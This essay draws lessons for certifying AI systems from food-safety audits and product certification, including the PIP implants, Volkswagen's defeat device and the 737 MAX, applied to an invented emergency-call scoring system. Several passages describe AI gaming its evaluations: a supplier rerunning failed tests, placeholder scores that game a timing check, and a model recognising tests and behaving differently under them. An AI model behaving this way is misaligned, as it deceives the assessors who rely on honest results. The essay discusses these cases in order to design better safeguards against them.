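Food producers control hazards mainly through a method called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). The international code on the subject, Codex Alimentarius' *General Principles of Food Hygiene* (2022), sets out seven principles. An invented peanut butter factory could apply them like this:

1. Analyse the hazards. Raw peanuts can carry salmonella, a bacterium that causes food poisoning.
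2. Find the critical control points, the steps where control is essential. Here that is roasting, because no later step kills salmonella.
3. Set a critical limit, such as a minimum roasting time and temperature.
4. Monitor it. A thermometer in the roaster records the temperature continuously.
5. Correct any deviation. If the roaster runs too cool, workers hold back the affected nuts, roast them again or destroy them, and look for the cause.
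6. Verify that the system works. Someone other than the person who monitors the roaster checks the thermometer's accuracy and has samples tested.
7. Keep records of all this.

The critical limit needs scientific evidence. The factory might use a study by the roaster's manufacturer on roasting time, temperature and the depth of the nut layer. HACCP also depends on ordinary hygiene, because roasting doesn't protect the nuts from rainwater that drips onto them afterwards. Under the code, a producer should review its plan whenever it changes its equipment or process. If no step can control a serious hazard, the producer should change the product or the process.

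Government inspectors check whether producers obey food law. Many retailers and manufacturers also want their suppliers to pass a private audit. The law doesn't require these audits, but a supplier needs one to keep selling to major retailers (Powell, Erdozain and colleagues, 2013, *Audits and inspections are never enough*). The auditor cannot demand records or close a plant, and nobody has to tell the authorities about a failed audit. Some audits cost as little as $1,000 in 2009, compared with $8,000 for an inspection by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to a New York Times investigation that CorpWatch reposted as *US: Food Problems Elude Private Inspectors*.

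### Why a clean sample cannot prove a batch safe

Laboratories also test samples from a lot, a quantity of food that a producer makes under the same conditions and marks with one number. Suppose the invented factory makes a 10-tonne lot of peanut butter, which is 400,000 portions of 25 grams. A laboratory tests 60 portions drawn at random, and the factory destroys the whole lot if any of them contains salmonella. If a share *p* of the portions is contaminated, the chance that the lot passes is (1 − *p*)^60.

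| Share contaminated | Contaminated portions in the lot | Chance that the lot passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20,000 | 5% |
| 1% | 4,000 | 55% |
| 0.1% | 400 | 94% |
| 0.01% | 40 | 99% |

The plan catches a badly contaminated lot but will usually pass one with 400 dangerous portions. By the 3/*n* rule used for output sampling, the laboratory would have to test about 3,000 portions and find no contamination to rule out a rate above 0.1%. The factory could spare the 75 kilograms this would use up. But to rule out contamination altogether, the laboratory would have to test every portion, which would destroy the whole lot.

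Real sampling can miss contamination more often than the formula suggests. If a leaking roof contaminated the nuts for 20 minutes in the afternoon, samples from the morning's production would all be clean. A laboratory test can also miss salmonella that is in the sample.

A producer can weaken the plan further by testing again after a bad result. If the factory accepts a lot when either of two tests is clean, a lot with 1% contamination passes 79% of the time instead of 55%. A clean second test doesn't cancel the first, because a contaminated lot often produces a clean sample. An AI supplier that repeats a failed safety test until the system passes makes the same mistake.

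For these reasons the Codex code favours controlling the process over relying on tests of finished food. Testing is still a good way to verify the process, because one positive sample is enough to show that the roasting or the hygiene has failed.

### Peanut Corporation of America

The Peanut Corporation of America supplied peanut butter and peanut paste to other food companies from a plant in Blakely, Georgia. Its products caused a salmonella outbreak in 2008 and 2009 with 714 confirmed illnesses and nine deaths, according to *Balancing Nutritional Value and Food Safety in Peanut Butter*, a 2026 review. Eugene Hatfield, an auditor from AIB International, had rated the plant "superior" in March 2008, about six months before the first reports of illness.

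Hatfield's job was a standard audit of manufacturing practice, priced at about $1,000. Food Engineering reported that AIB's most thorough audit cost $20,000 to $30,000. He had less than a day to audit a plant that processed several million pounds of peanuts a month. According to the New York Times investigation, he asked for more time, but the company agreed to pay for it only in future audits.

The auditor was not required to test for salmonella. He checked that the plant had a system for testing its products but apparently did not ask for the results. The company's own tests had been finding salmonella since June 2007. Pink Sheet (2009), a trade publication, counted 12 such findings and reported that the company released ingredients after outside laboratories returned some negative results.

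The company also knew when Hatfield was coming. A former manager told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that workers cleaned the plant thoroughly only before AIB's annual visits, and that the plant was a mess again within weeks.

AIB's president, James Munyon, defended the audit in Food Engineering's *AIB claims mass media left out important information* (2009). He said Hatfield had 30 years in the food industry and extensive experience with peanuts, whereas the Times had described him as an expert in fresh produce. But after the outbreak, Hatfield wrote to a colleague that he had never thought salmonella could survive in peanut butter.

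The other inspections were a better argument for Munyon. A second private auditor, NSF Cook & Thurber, scored the plant 91 out of 100 in April 2008, and Georgia's state inspectors found only minor problems that year. An insurance company had paid for the NSF audit, so the plant's payments to its auditor can't fully explain the favourable results. Both private auditors noticed mould and a risk of raw nuts contaminating roasted ones, but these findings hardly affected the scores.

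Nestlé's own auditors reached a different conclusion. In 2002 they found that the Georgia plant had no plan for controlling hazards such as salmonella, as Bart Stupak, the congressman who led the investigation, told a hearing (Stupak (2009), *Stupak statement on industry's role in protecting the nation's food supply*). In 2006 they found similar problems at a Texas plant owned by the same company, and Nestlé refused to buy from it. Another congressman, Henry Waxman, said an earlier third-party audit had also found that the Georgia plant had no critical control points (CIDRAP News (2009), *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients*). An outsider could therefore find the main weakness without a laboratory, by asking which step was supposed to kill the salmonella.

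Fraud made the auditors' work harder. Managers had shipped peanut products before test results arrived and had fabricated certificates stating that food was free of dangerous bacteria. A judge sentenced the company's owner, Stewart Parnell, to 28 years in prison (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Peanut Company President Receives Largest Criminal Sentence in Food Safety Case*). A one-day visit would rarely expose such a scheme, but an auditor who got every result directly from the laboratory would have had a much better chance. An AI assessor can likewise ask outside testers for their results instead of relying on the supplier's copies.

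### Jensen Farms

In 2011, cantaloupes from Jensen Farms, a family farm in Colorado, caused an outbreak of listeriosis, a bacterial infection. *Multistate Outbreak of Listeriosis Linked to Whole Cantaloupes from Jensen Farms, Colorado* (2012), published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives a final count of 147 illnesses and 33 deaths. On 25 July, about five weeks before Colorado reported the first cases to the CDC, an auditor spent about four hours in the farm's packing shed and scored it 96%, which earned the farm another "superior" rating.

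The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Report on the Investigation of the Outbreak of Listeria monocytogenes in Cantaloupe* (2012) describes how the farm hired Primus Labs, one of the largest food auditors in the United States, which subcontracted the audit to Bio Food Safety. The auditor worked through a checklist and marked the farm down for wooden packing tables, open doors and a lack of hot water for washing hands.

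He also saw the most serious problem, and wrote on the front page of his report that the farm added nothing to its wash water to kill bacteria. He deducted no points for this, because Primus's policy allowed deductions only for breaches of FDA regulations. The FDA had published draft guidance on melons in 2009 but had no specific regulation for processing them. Jerry Walzel, the subcontractor's president, told the committee's staff that "guidelines are opinions."

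The auditor did not recognise the danger in the farm's new washing and drying machine, which had previously been used for potatoes and was hard to clean. After the outbreak, the FDA took 39 samples from around the facility and found listeria in 13. Private audits did not usually include this kind of swabbing, though Primus expected buyers to demand it from then on.

The farm had bought the machine to improve safety. The Jensen brothers said that Walzel, who had audited them in 2010, had called their old cooler a food safety "hotspot" and suggested replacing it. Walzel told the committee's staff that he couldn't remember whether he had given this advice. Unlike the old cooler, the new machine did not use chlorinated water. Anyone redoing the hazard analysis after this change would have had to ask what now killed the bacteria. The assessor should ask the same kind of question about each monthly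 update of the hypothetical emergency-call system.

Primus passed 98.7% of the facilities it audited in 2010. A buyer learns little from a pass that common. If 5% of facilities were dangerous, and every facility that failed was one of them, a pass would lower the chance that a facility was dangerous from 5% to about 3.7%, and in practice by less. Good farms or good preparation might partly explain the high pass rate, but buyers seem to have paid little attention to anything beyond the pass. Executives at Frontera Produce, which distributed the melons, couldn't recall a buyer ever asking a grower with a passing grade to fix something.

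An AI assessor could easily end up in the auditor's position while most harmonised standards are missing. She might notice that the emergency-call supplier has stopped testing on callers with speech impairments, but have no rule that lets her fail the supplier. A total score makes this worse, because good records can outweigh a deadly fault. Primus automatically failed a facility for a single fault on its list of "egregious" ones, but the list did not include unchlorinated water. A better scheme would let the assessor refuse a certificate for any uncontrolled hazard that could kill someone, whether or not a rule names it.

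### Melamine in infant formula

In 2008, contaminated infant formula gave Chinese babies kidney stones. Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues (2009), in *The Melamine Incident*, report 294,000 cases and six deaths by December 2008. People at milk-collecting stations had watered down raw milk and added melamine, an industrial chemical used in plastics, to hide the dilution.

The trick worked because the usual tests for protein measure nitrogen, which protein contains, and the laboratory multiplies the result by a fixed factor to estimate the protein. Melamine is two-thirds nitrogen, as *FTIR Spectroscopy Coupled with Principal Component Analysis for Rapid Screening* notes. With the usual factor for milk, 6.38, a gram of melamine counts as more than four grams of protein.

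Chinese inspectors were not looking for melamine, because the standards for baby formula did not include a test for it. They also had less reason to visit the largest producer involved, the Sanlu Group, because it had an exemption from inspection. A company with a good record and a large market share could apply for an exemption after its products had passed three times in a row, and inspectors then made only annual spot checks, according to China Daily (2008). China abolished exemptions for all food producers on 17 September 2008, as the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Commercial Information Circular No. 473/2008* (2008) announced.

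Regulators had a warning in 2007 that the protein test could be cheated, when somebody put melamine in an ingredient for American pet food. Sanlu received complaints from parents from December 2007 and found melamine in its products in June 2008, but told the local government only in August. Investigators found melamine in the formula of 22 manufacturers, which suggests that the weakness lay in the test and the supply chain more than in one company.

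Any AI test that measures a substitute for the thing people want has the same weakness. A supplier could meet the three-second limit for emergency-call scores by immediately showing a score of 50 for every call and replacing it with the real one ten seconds later. The system would get a perfect result on the timing test, but the dispatcher would have no useful score until then. A developer could also produce this behaviour unintentionally by training a system to do well on the timing test. The assessor can guard against it by changing the measure from time to time and by checking the final result in a different way, as a chemist would by testing milk for protein itself.

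### Whether inspection reduces illness

These cases show that a business can score high on an audit and still have an outbreak, but they do not show how often auditors fail. Journalists and politicians usually look up a company's audits only after an outbreak. AIB alone inspected more than 10,000 sites in 2008. To judge whether inspection works, researchers need to compare many businesses, including those without outbreaks.

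Powell and colleagues knew of no study that had compared private audit scores with outbreaks. They cite a study by Jones and colleagues of over 160,000 government restaurant inspections in Tennessee, which found that restaurants with outbreaks had scored no differently from the others. Researchers in Miami found much the same. This is fairly strong evidence that inspection scores do not predict outbreaks, but inspections could still prevent illness if restaurants fix what the inspector finds. An outbreak may also start with a contaminated ingredient that no restaurant inspector could have noticed.

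Inspection scores also depend on the inspector's schedule and previous visit. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel, 2020) analysed about 12,000 inspections of restaurants and other food businesses. Inspectors cited about 3% fewer violations with each further inspection in a day, so the fourth business would get about 9% fewer citations than if it had been first. They also cited about 5% fewer when a visit risked keeping them past their usual finishing time, and more after visiting a business with bad results.

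The doctors who review emergency calls may well tire in the same way. The assessor should give them the calls in random order and limit the number per session. If they always hear the oldest software version's calls first, a new version could look better only because the doctors are tired by then.

The best-known evidence that publishing inspection results can reduce illness comes from Los Angeles County, which began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998. In a 2003 paper, Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie compared the county with the rest of California and found that the county's hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. A plausible explanation was that customers could avoid restaurants with a C, which gave owners a reason to clean up.

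Daniel Ho and colleagues challenged this result in 2019 with more hospital records and new data on illnesses that doctors must report. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before the grades appeared, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. When they applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same "effect".

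The later study is more convincing, because grades in Los Angeles can't explain why illness also fell in counties without them. Inspectors visited restaurants both before and after 1998 and only the display of grades was new, so the study does not show that inspection is useless. It shows how easily a safety scheme can get credit for an improvement that would have happened without it. If a country introduces AI certificates just after a year with unusually many AI accidents, a simple before-and-after comparison will probably make the certificates look more effective than they are.

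### Accredited auditors and recent changes in American inspection

The House committee's staff noted that the FDA did not regulate private auditors within the United States. For imported food, a 2011 law required the agency to set up an accreditation system. Auditors in this programme must conduct certification audits unannounced and notify the FDA immediately if they find a serious risk to public health. Either rule might have helped at the Blakely plant.

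The programme has achieved little so far, mainly because few companies use it. Certification is voluntary for most importers, and its main benefit is faster entry for their goods through another voluntary scheme, which has attracted few members. Most foreign suppliers still rely on ordinary private audits. There seems to be no published evidence on whether accredited certification has reduced illness. An AI scheme with strict rules for assessors could fail in the same way if suppliers can choose an easier audit at no disadvantage.

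Government inspection has its own gaps. In January 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the FDA had inspected an average of 917 foreign food facilities a year from 2018 to 2023, about 5% of its target. In May 2025 the FDA said it would make more unannounced inspections abroad. That should make it harder for facilities to prepare for a visit, but it does little to relieve the shortage of inspectors.

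Even constant inspection can fail if nobody acts on the findings. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) oversees meat plants, where inspectors are present every working day. In 2024, listeria in liverwurst from a Boar's Head plant in Virginia caused an outbreak that killed ten people. Inspectors had recorded dozens of violations there in the preceding year. The USDA's review of the outbreak, which Penn State Food Safety (2025) reposted, recommends improvements.

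From January 2025 the USDA also tested its samples for all species of listeria, not just the one that causes most human illness. The harmless species live in the same conditions, so finding them is an early warning that the harmful one could be present. The emergency-call assessor can use small errors in the same way. If the system often scores minor strokes 10 points too low, she should look harder for severe strokes with dangerously low scores, which are much rarer.

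Other changes have weakened the system. The FDA had planned to require detailed tracing records for high-risk foods from January 2026, but the date is now July 2028. In July 2025 the CDC cut the number of germs its main surveillance network must track from eight to two. One of the six it dropped was *Cyclospora*, a parasite that causes prolonged diarrhoea.

A record *Cyclospora* outbreak followed in 2026. Michigan had reported 9,253 cases by 28 July, including probable cases (Food Safety Magazine, 2026). The reduced surveillance may have made no difference, because states kept counting cases themselves. In a letter to the producer Taylor Farms, Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, alleged that the company's private dealings with the government may have delayed the response. He requested records but did not establish that this happened. If it did, better farm inspection would not have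 prevented the delay, which came after people had fallen ill.

### Comparing food with AI

Most of the elements of food safety have a counterpart in the invented emergency-call system.

| Element | In food | In the emergency-call system |
|---|---|---|
| Control point | Roasting kills salmonella | A fixed rule gives a high score to any call that reports someone isn't breathing |
| Critical limit | Minimum time and temperature in the roaster | Minimum sound quality, below which the dispatcher sees a warning instead of a score |
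| Lot | Jars made under the same conditions | Calls scored by the same version with the same settings |
| Contaminant | Salmonella or melamine | Planted training data, or labels that mistake strokes for drunkenness |
| Recall | Shops remove the jars and customers return them | The supplier restores the previous version |
| Traceability | A lot number leads back to the farm and forward to the shops | The log links each score to a software version, and the version to its training data |

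The comparison works best for control points. The supplier can list the steps between the caller's first word and the dispatcher's decision, and ask at each one what could go wrong and what would stop it. If the call is in a language the system handles badly, there may be no step that reliably catches the error. Under the Codex code, the supplier should then change the process, for instance by sending such calls straight to a dispatcher without a score. But AI has no control as general as roasting, which kills salmonella from any source.

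Food scientists can also measure a contaminant and estimate how much is harmful. For melamine, experts convened by the World Health Organization used experiments on rats to make a cautious estimate of the daily dose that would give about 10% of the animals bladder stones, which was 35 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. They divided this by 200 to allow for differences between rats and people, the sensitivity of infants and weak data, which gave a tolerable daily intake of about 0.2 milligrams per kilogram. Gossner and colleagues estimate that Chinese infants who drank the worst-affected brand took in 40 to 120 times that amount.

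Nobody can do this calculation for a low urgency score. A score of 30 for a cardiac arrest may be fatal, but only if the dispatcher follows it. There is also no laboratory test for a wrong score. Food safety differs only in degree, since experts set the melamine limit after the outbreak and could not say at what concentration the stones begin to form. But a food inspector can usually rely on a limit that someone else has set, while an AI assessor often has to help create one.

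A faulty model can spread faster than contaminated food. A bad lot of peanut butter harms some of the people who eat from it, while other lots may be fine. A faulty update to the emergency-call system affects every dispatch centre that installs it, on the same day. Suppose twelve centres each receive 500 life-threatening calls a day, and an update raises the share of those calls given dangerously low scores from 1% to 3%. That adds ten dangerous scores a day at each centre, or 360 across all twelve if the supplier takes three days to notice.

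The supplier can limit this by creating something like a food lot. If it installs each update at one centre first and waits three days, the same fault causes 30 extra dangerous scores instead of 360. The first centre's callers still bear the risk, so dispatchers there should probably not rely on the new scores during the trial.

Withdrawing a faulty product is the only thing that is clearly easier with AI than with food. The Peanut Corporation recall covered more than 3,900 products from over 350 companies, according to Powell and colleagues, and some jars must have stayed in kitchen cupboards. A supplier that runs its AI system on its own servers can replace a faulty version everywhere within minutes. A developer can't do this with a model whose weights anyone can download, because it can't delete other people's copies.

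Withdrawing the faulty version also doesn't help the callers it has already scored. Under the Codex code, producers who recall a product should also consider other food made under similar conditions. The dispatch centre could do something similar by running the last few hours' low-scoring calls through the previous version and phoning back anyone whose score rises sharply. To do this, it must keep recordings for at least that long.

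## What product certification shows

A product certifier judges a design and then tries to make sure that the factory keeps building to it, whereas a food inspector judges a process that produces a new batch every day. The best-known certifier is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American testing organisation that insurers helped to start in 1894 because faulty wiring was setting fire to buildings they had insured. Its mark now goes on 22 billion products a year, according to Brundage and colleagues.

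### How a kettle gets its mark

A maker who wants a certification mark for a new kettle sends the certifier a few samples and a list of parts. A laboratory tests the samples against a written standard by boiling them dry, spilling water over the base and measuring whether any current reaches the handle. An inspector then visits the factory to see whether it can build the same kettle every time. If the samples and the factory both pass, the certifier licenses the maker to print the mark on that model, built from those parts, for as long as the contract lasts.

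The contract also lets inspectors return without notice, and UL's inspectors typically do so about four times a year. They take kettles off the line and compare the parts with the list. Certifiers may also buy kettles in shops and repeat the tests on them, since a factory could keep a few good ones ready for inspectors. A maker whose kettles fail has to correct them or lose the licence.

The original test can't show what the maker will do next month. If the maker switches to a cheaper thermostat, every kettle from then on will have it, so a certifier can catch the change by buying one kettle. Faults in only some of the kettles take more purchases to find. If one kettle in ten has the cheaper thermostat, a certifier who buys five has a 41% chance of getting at least one of them, and needs to buy 29 for a 95% chance.

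In the EU, makers of most products put on the CE marking themselves and accept legal responsibility for it. For riskier products, such as breast implants, a notified body must first take part in the assessment, and its four-digit number appears beside the marking. Even with a number, the marking doesn't show that the notified body tested any item, because it may only have audited the maker's quality system and read the design file. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the hypothetical emergency-call system would carry a CE marking without a number, so a dispatch centre that knew the rule could tell that no notified body had assessed the system.

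### PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone gel breast implants. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland, its notified body from 1997, approved PIP's quality system and, in March 2004, the design of the implant, which specified a gel from the supplier NuSil. But since October 2002 PIP had been filling many implants with its own unapproved gel. PIP sold almost a million faulty implants between 2001 and 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors. TÜV checked PIP on site 13 times from 1997 to 2010 and found no breach. French government inspectors discovered the unapproved gel in March 2010.

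TÜV's visits failed because it announced them. According to the Bundesgerichtshof (2020), Germany's highest civil court, PIP switched production to the approved gel before each visit and hid all traces of the unapproved gel. More frequent announced visits would probably have found nothing either.

The purchase records could have exposed the fraud. PIP deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from its database, but it didn't falsify the records for NuSil gel. Those showed that purchases fell steeply from 2002 and stopped entirely in 2004, when PIP made about 20,000 of the implants, as many as in the previous three years together. The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, noted that TÜV's auditors acknowledged checking these accounts. It accepted that an unannounced visit would have uncovered the fraud, and that the supplier could have confirmed it by stating how much gel it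 had delivered.

TÜV Rheinland replies in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that its role was to verify procedures, not to test finished implants, and that PIP deceived it too. The French criminal courts did find that TÜV was a victim of the fraud. In the civil case, TÜV argued that matching gel to implants was complicated because PIP bought many materials, made other implants and held stocks. That argument is weak for a year with record output and no purchases. TÜV's other argument, which is more troubling for anyone who relies on incident reports, was that about 0.04% of PIP's gel implants had ruptured between 2002 and 2007, a rate in line with other makers', and that the rate rose only at the end of 2009.

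Courts have spent more than a decade considering whether TÜV must compensate patients. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records, but that it had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. In 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that patients could not base a claim on the contract between TÜV and PIP. They could still sue for negligence, because the law on notified bodies is also meant to protect patients.

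In February 2021 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence held TÜV liable, admitted claims from 13,456 women and confirmed a provisional payment of €3,000 each for anxiety, about €40 million in total (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). In May a Paris appeal court also found TÜV liable, but only for the period from September 2006, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported.

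In 2023, the Cour de cassation upheld the southern court's finding of negligence but annulled its order for compensation. The lower court had held TÜV responsible for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and TÜV should have noticed it at an audit in November 2004. A court in Lyon had to reconsider the damages. In two 2024 rulings, the Cour de cassation again accepted that the certifier could be liable for not making inspections that might have revealed the defect, according to Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026).

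Under the 2017 rule, a certifier that never opens the purchase records will never see the evidence in them that would oblige it to act. The French courts could avoid this problem because TÜV's auditors had looked at the records. EU policy has moved towards requiring certifiers to look for such evidence. In 2013 the European Commission issued guidance on unannounced audits, for which it said there was no established practice. The current Medical Devices Regulation requires at least one such audit every five years, with tests on a sample of devices.

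The PIP case suggests that assessors of AI systems should compare a supplier's output with its use of the approved component, using a figure from someone other than the supplier. The emergency-call assessor could ask the language model's developer how much text it processed for the supplier last month. If the dispatch centre received 300,000 calls and the developer billed for only enough text to score 60,000, something other than the approved model probably scored the rest, and the assessor should then visit without notice.

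### Volkswagen's emissions software

Every car sold in the United States needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and its maker must certify to the agency that it will meet emission limits, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The official test puts the car on rollers and follows a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised the sequence and turned the emission controls fully on. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. About 590,000 cars sold in the United States had this software, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

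Volkswagen later improved the cheat through a software update. Its engineers suspected that the test mode was damaging exhaust parts, so in 2014 they made the cars start in road mode and switch to test mode only when the software detected a test. To improve detection, they had the software monitor the angle of the steering wheel, because a car being tested on rollers doesn't need to be steered. The company told regulators and customers that the update was meant to fix durability and emissions problems.

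In March 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published on-road measurements of the cars' emissions, which were far higher than in the official test. They used portable equipment and didn't need to see the software. For the next 18 months, Volkswagen staff gave regulators false technical explanations. The EPA formally accused the company on 18 September 2015 and announced a week later that it would start screening cars for such software, according to the agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

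Under the EU's revised system, the European Commission can test cars itself and withdraw approvals, and member states must test cars already on the road, the European Court of Auditors reports. But the auditors warned that carmakers might adapt their cars to the new road tests too, according to Agence Europe, and that high costs might limit independent testing, according to EUbusiness.

A language model may recognise a test even if nobody intended it to, so an AI certifier can't rely on the supplier's honesty to prevent this. She should measure the same property in tests and in use, and treat an unexplained gap as a failure. If, for example, the emergency-call system gives 99.2% of life-threatening test calls a high enough score but only 97% of similar live calls, the certificate could lapse after 30 days unless the supplier explains the difference and the assessor can confirm the explanation.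 A deadline matters because Volkswagen stalled regulators for a year and a half. Volkswagen's disguised update is also a good reason to replay the recorded calls on every new version, however harmless the supplier says it is.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading. The program used data from a single sensor, according to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*.

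Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed and let it move the horizontal tail surface by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. The company later extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. But the safety assessment it gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still listed the 0.6-degree limit, so the FAA approved the analysis of a much weaker system.

The FAA relied on Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. Brundage and colleagues report that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees in this role perceived undue pressure from managers, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. According to Business Jet Traveler, one of these employees raised concerns within Boeing about MCAS in 2016, including that it might activate repeatedly, but did not report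 them to the FAA.

A congressional investigation found that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical and had played down that it was a new system, to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and more pilot training, Good Morning America reported. Pilots therefore knew little about MCAS, although federal guidelines assumed that they would respond to a malfunction within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds.

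Delegation to the maker doesn't fully explain the 737 MAX crashes, because FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). An independent certifier whose managers feared losing a client could have done the same. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames Boeing's engineers, its management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Later that year Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened whistleblower protections.

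For AI, any increase in what a system may do without a person should require a new risk assessment, even if the software hardly changes. Suppose an update to the emergency-call system sends an ambulance automatically whenever the score exceeds 95. Before the update, a dispatcher could ignore a wrong score of 97 for a minor case, but now the same error could send away the only free ambulance in a rural district. An assessment of the old system would not have covered this risk, because such errors did little harm as long as a person decided. The supplier's employees should also be able to report faults to the certifier without asking a manager.

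### The queue for medical-device certificates

Stricter certification needs more assessors. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation, which tightened the rules after the PIP breast implant scandal, took full effect in May 2021. The assessors, called notified bodies, had to qualify again. Only about 20 had done so by then, and about 50 had by 2025.

By October 2022, makers had submitted 8,120 applications, but the notified bodies had issued only 1,990 certificates. A certificate commonly took 13 to 18 months, partly because many makers sent incomplete files. Notified bodies generally charge a few hundred euros an hour, so a 300-hour review at €300 an hour would cost €90,000. A large maker can spread this over many sales, but a small one might give up a device that only a few hundred patients need.

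Hospitals risked losing devices whose old certificates were about to expire. In March 2023 the EU therefore extended the deadline from May 2024 to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others, if the maker applied for a new certificate in time. Because of the queue for new certificates, many devices stayed on the market under the rules that the EU had wanted to replace. In December 2025 the Commission proposed further relief, including lower fees for small firms and periodic reviews in place of the five-year limit on certificates.

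This experience supports the EU legislators' caution about requiring notified bodies for every high-risk AI system. Suppose 1,000 systems each need 60 days of an assessor's time, and there are 150 qualified assessors who each work 200 days a year. Assessing every system once would take two years. If each system has twelve updates a year, and each update takes an assessor ten days, the updates alone would need 120,000 days a year, four times what the assessors can provide. Training more assessors would help, but a certifier also needs a way to avoid assessing every update from scratch.

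### Approving changes in advance

The FDA lets the maker of a medical device submit a "predetermined change control plan" when it applies for approval. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes it describes without a new application for each one. Congress wrote this into law in December 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024.

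A plan has three parts. The right-hand column applies them to the invented emergency-call system, with invented thresholds.

| Part of the plan | What the maker sets out | Emergency-call example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes it intends to make | Monthly retraining on new calls from the same region, with the same language model |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain the system, test the result and release the update | At least 99% of 1,000 new life-threatening calls must score 80 or more, and the gap between fluent and non-fluent callers must not exceed one percentage point |
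| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the maker will control the risks | Retraining may improve scores for strokes but worsen those for rare emergencies, so the test includes extra calls about poisoning and drowning |

If an update fails a test in the protocol, the maker should record the failure and not release the update. The plan must be specific and can't cover a change that gives the device a new intended use. The plan's main advantage is that the regulator and the maker agree on the pass marks before either knows which updates will fail.

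The maker still runs the tests, so it could hide a failure as PIP hid its gel. For the emergency-call system, an outside assessor could keep the test calls and run them herself, which would take hours instead of the ten days assumed above.

A plan can also allow a slow decline if it compares each version only with the one before. Suppose the approved system gives 99.2% of life-threatening calls a high enough score, and each update may be up to 0.2 percentage points worse than the last. After twelve updates the figure could fall to 96.8%, even though every update passed. The protocol should therefore compare each version with the one the assessor originally approved, and set a minimum that no version may fall below.

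### Whether a model is a product type

In product law, a "type" is a specimen that represents every unit the factory will build. An AI model fits this idea better than a kettle in one respect, because all copies of a model's weights can be identical and anyone who has the weights can verify this with a digital fingerprint. The certifier doesn't need to inspect later copies for differences, whereas a kettle factory could switch to a cheaper thermostat in later units.

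The resemblance is weaker for behaviour. If a kettle's safety switch works at 220 and 240 volts, an engineer can be confident that it works at 230, so a laboratory can test the kettle at the extremes of its normal use and assume that it is safe in between. A language model can respond very differently to similar sentences. The emergency-call system might score "I have a crushing pain in my chest" at 92 and "my chest hurts badly" at 88, but "there's an elephant sitting on my chest" at 35. The assessor therefore has to sample the whole range of calls, and her certificate should describe the kinds she sampled.

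Someone also has to decide when a changed product has become a new type. The 737 MAX was legally a variant of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967, so Boeing didn't need to have every part of the design certified again. Its status as a variant also limited how much new training pilots needed. An AI supplier would have a similar reason to call a completely different model "version 4.1". The certifier shouldn't rely on the name, but could replay the same 1,000 calls on both versions. If many scores move by more than 20 points, the certifier could assess the system as a new type even when average accuracy is unchanged.

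### A good record on simple hazards

Brundage and colleagues see consumer-product testing as evidence that certification can work at scale. Retailers ask for proof of compliance, insurers factor it into premiums, and authorities test products on sale and can order recalls. Demand for testing has also produced competent laboratories over time, which is encouraging for AI, where there are few qualified auditors. A handful of large testing firms now dominate the industry because they can use the same equipment and field engineers for many kinds of product. But Brundage and colleagues add that governments have often had to make testing compulsory before all manufacturers took part.

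The long record of product certification is weaker evidence of its benefits than it appears. The 22 billion UL marks show that manufacturers want the mark, but they don't measure how many fires it prevents. Better wiring rules and circuit breakers also made homes safer, so measuring how much certification contributed would require a comparison group, as with the restaurant grades in Los Angeles. The PIP, Volkswagen and Boeing cases, like the food outbreaks, don't show how often certification fails.

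Liability gives certifiers a reason to be careful, but it works slowly. PIP went into liquidation in March 2010, the month inspectors found the gel, which left TÜV as the obvious company to sue. Thirteen years later, the French courts had not settled what TÜV owed. A certifier's manager who decides today how many days to spend on an audit may have retired before a court judges that decision.

TÜV verified PIP's procedures, the EPA's certificates for Volkswagen relied on a repeatable laboratory test, and the FAA had a safety assessment of an earlier version of Boeing's MCAS. All three looked fine. Critics can cite them as evidence that certification checks what is easy to check, but the checks that would have exposed the problems weren't especially difficult either. An auditor could have compared two numbers in PIP's accounts, university researchers drove Volkswagen's cars on the road, and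 Boeing already had the simulator result. The people with the authority to demand these checks either had no clear duty to do so or had reasons not to.

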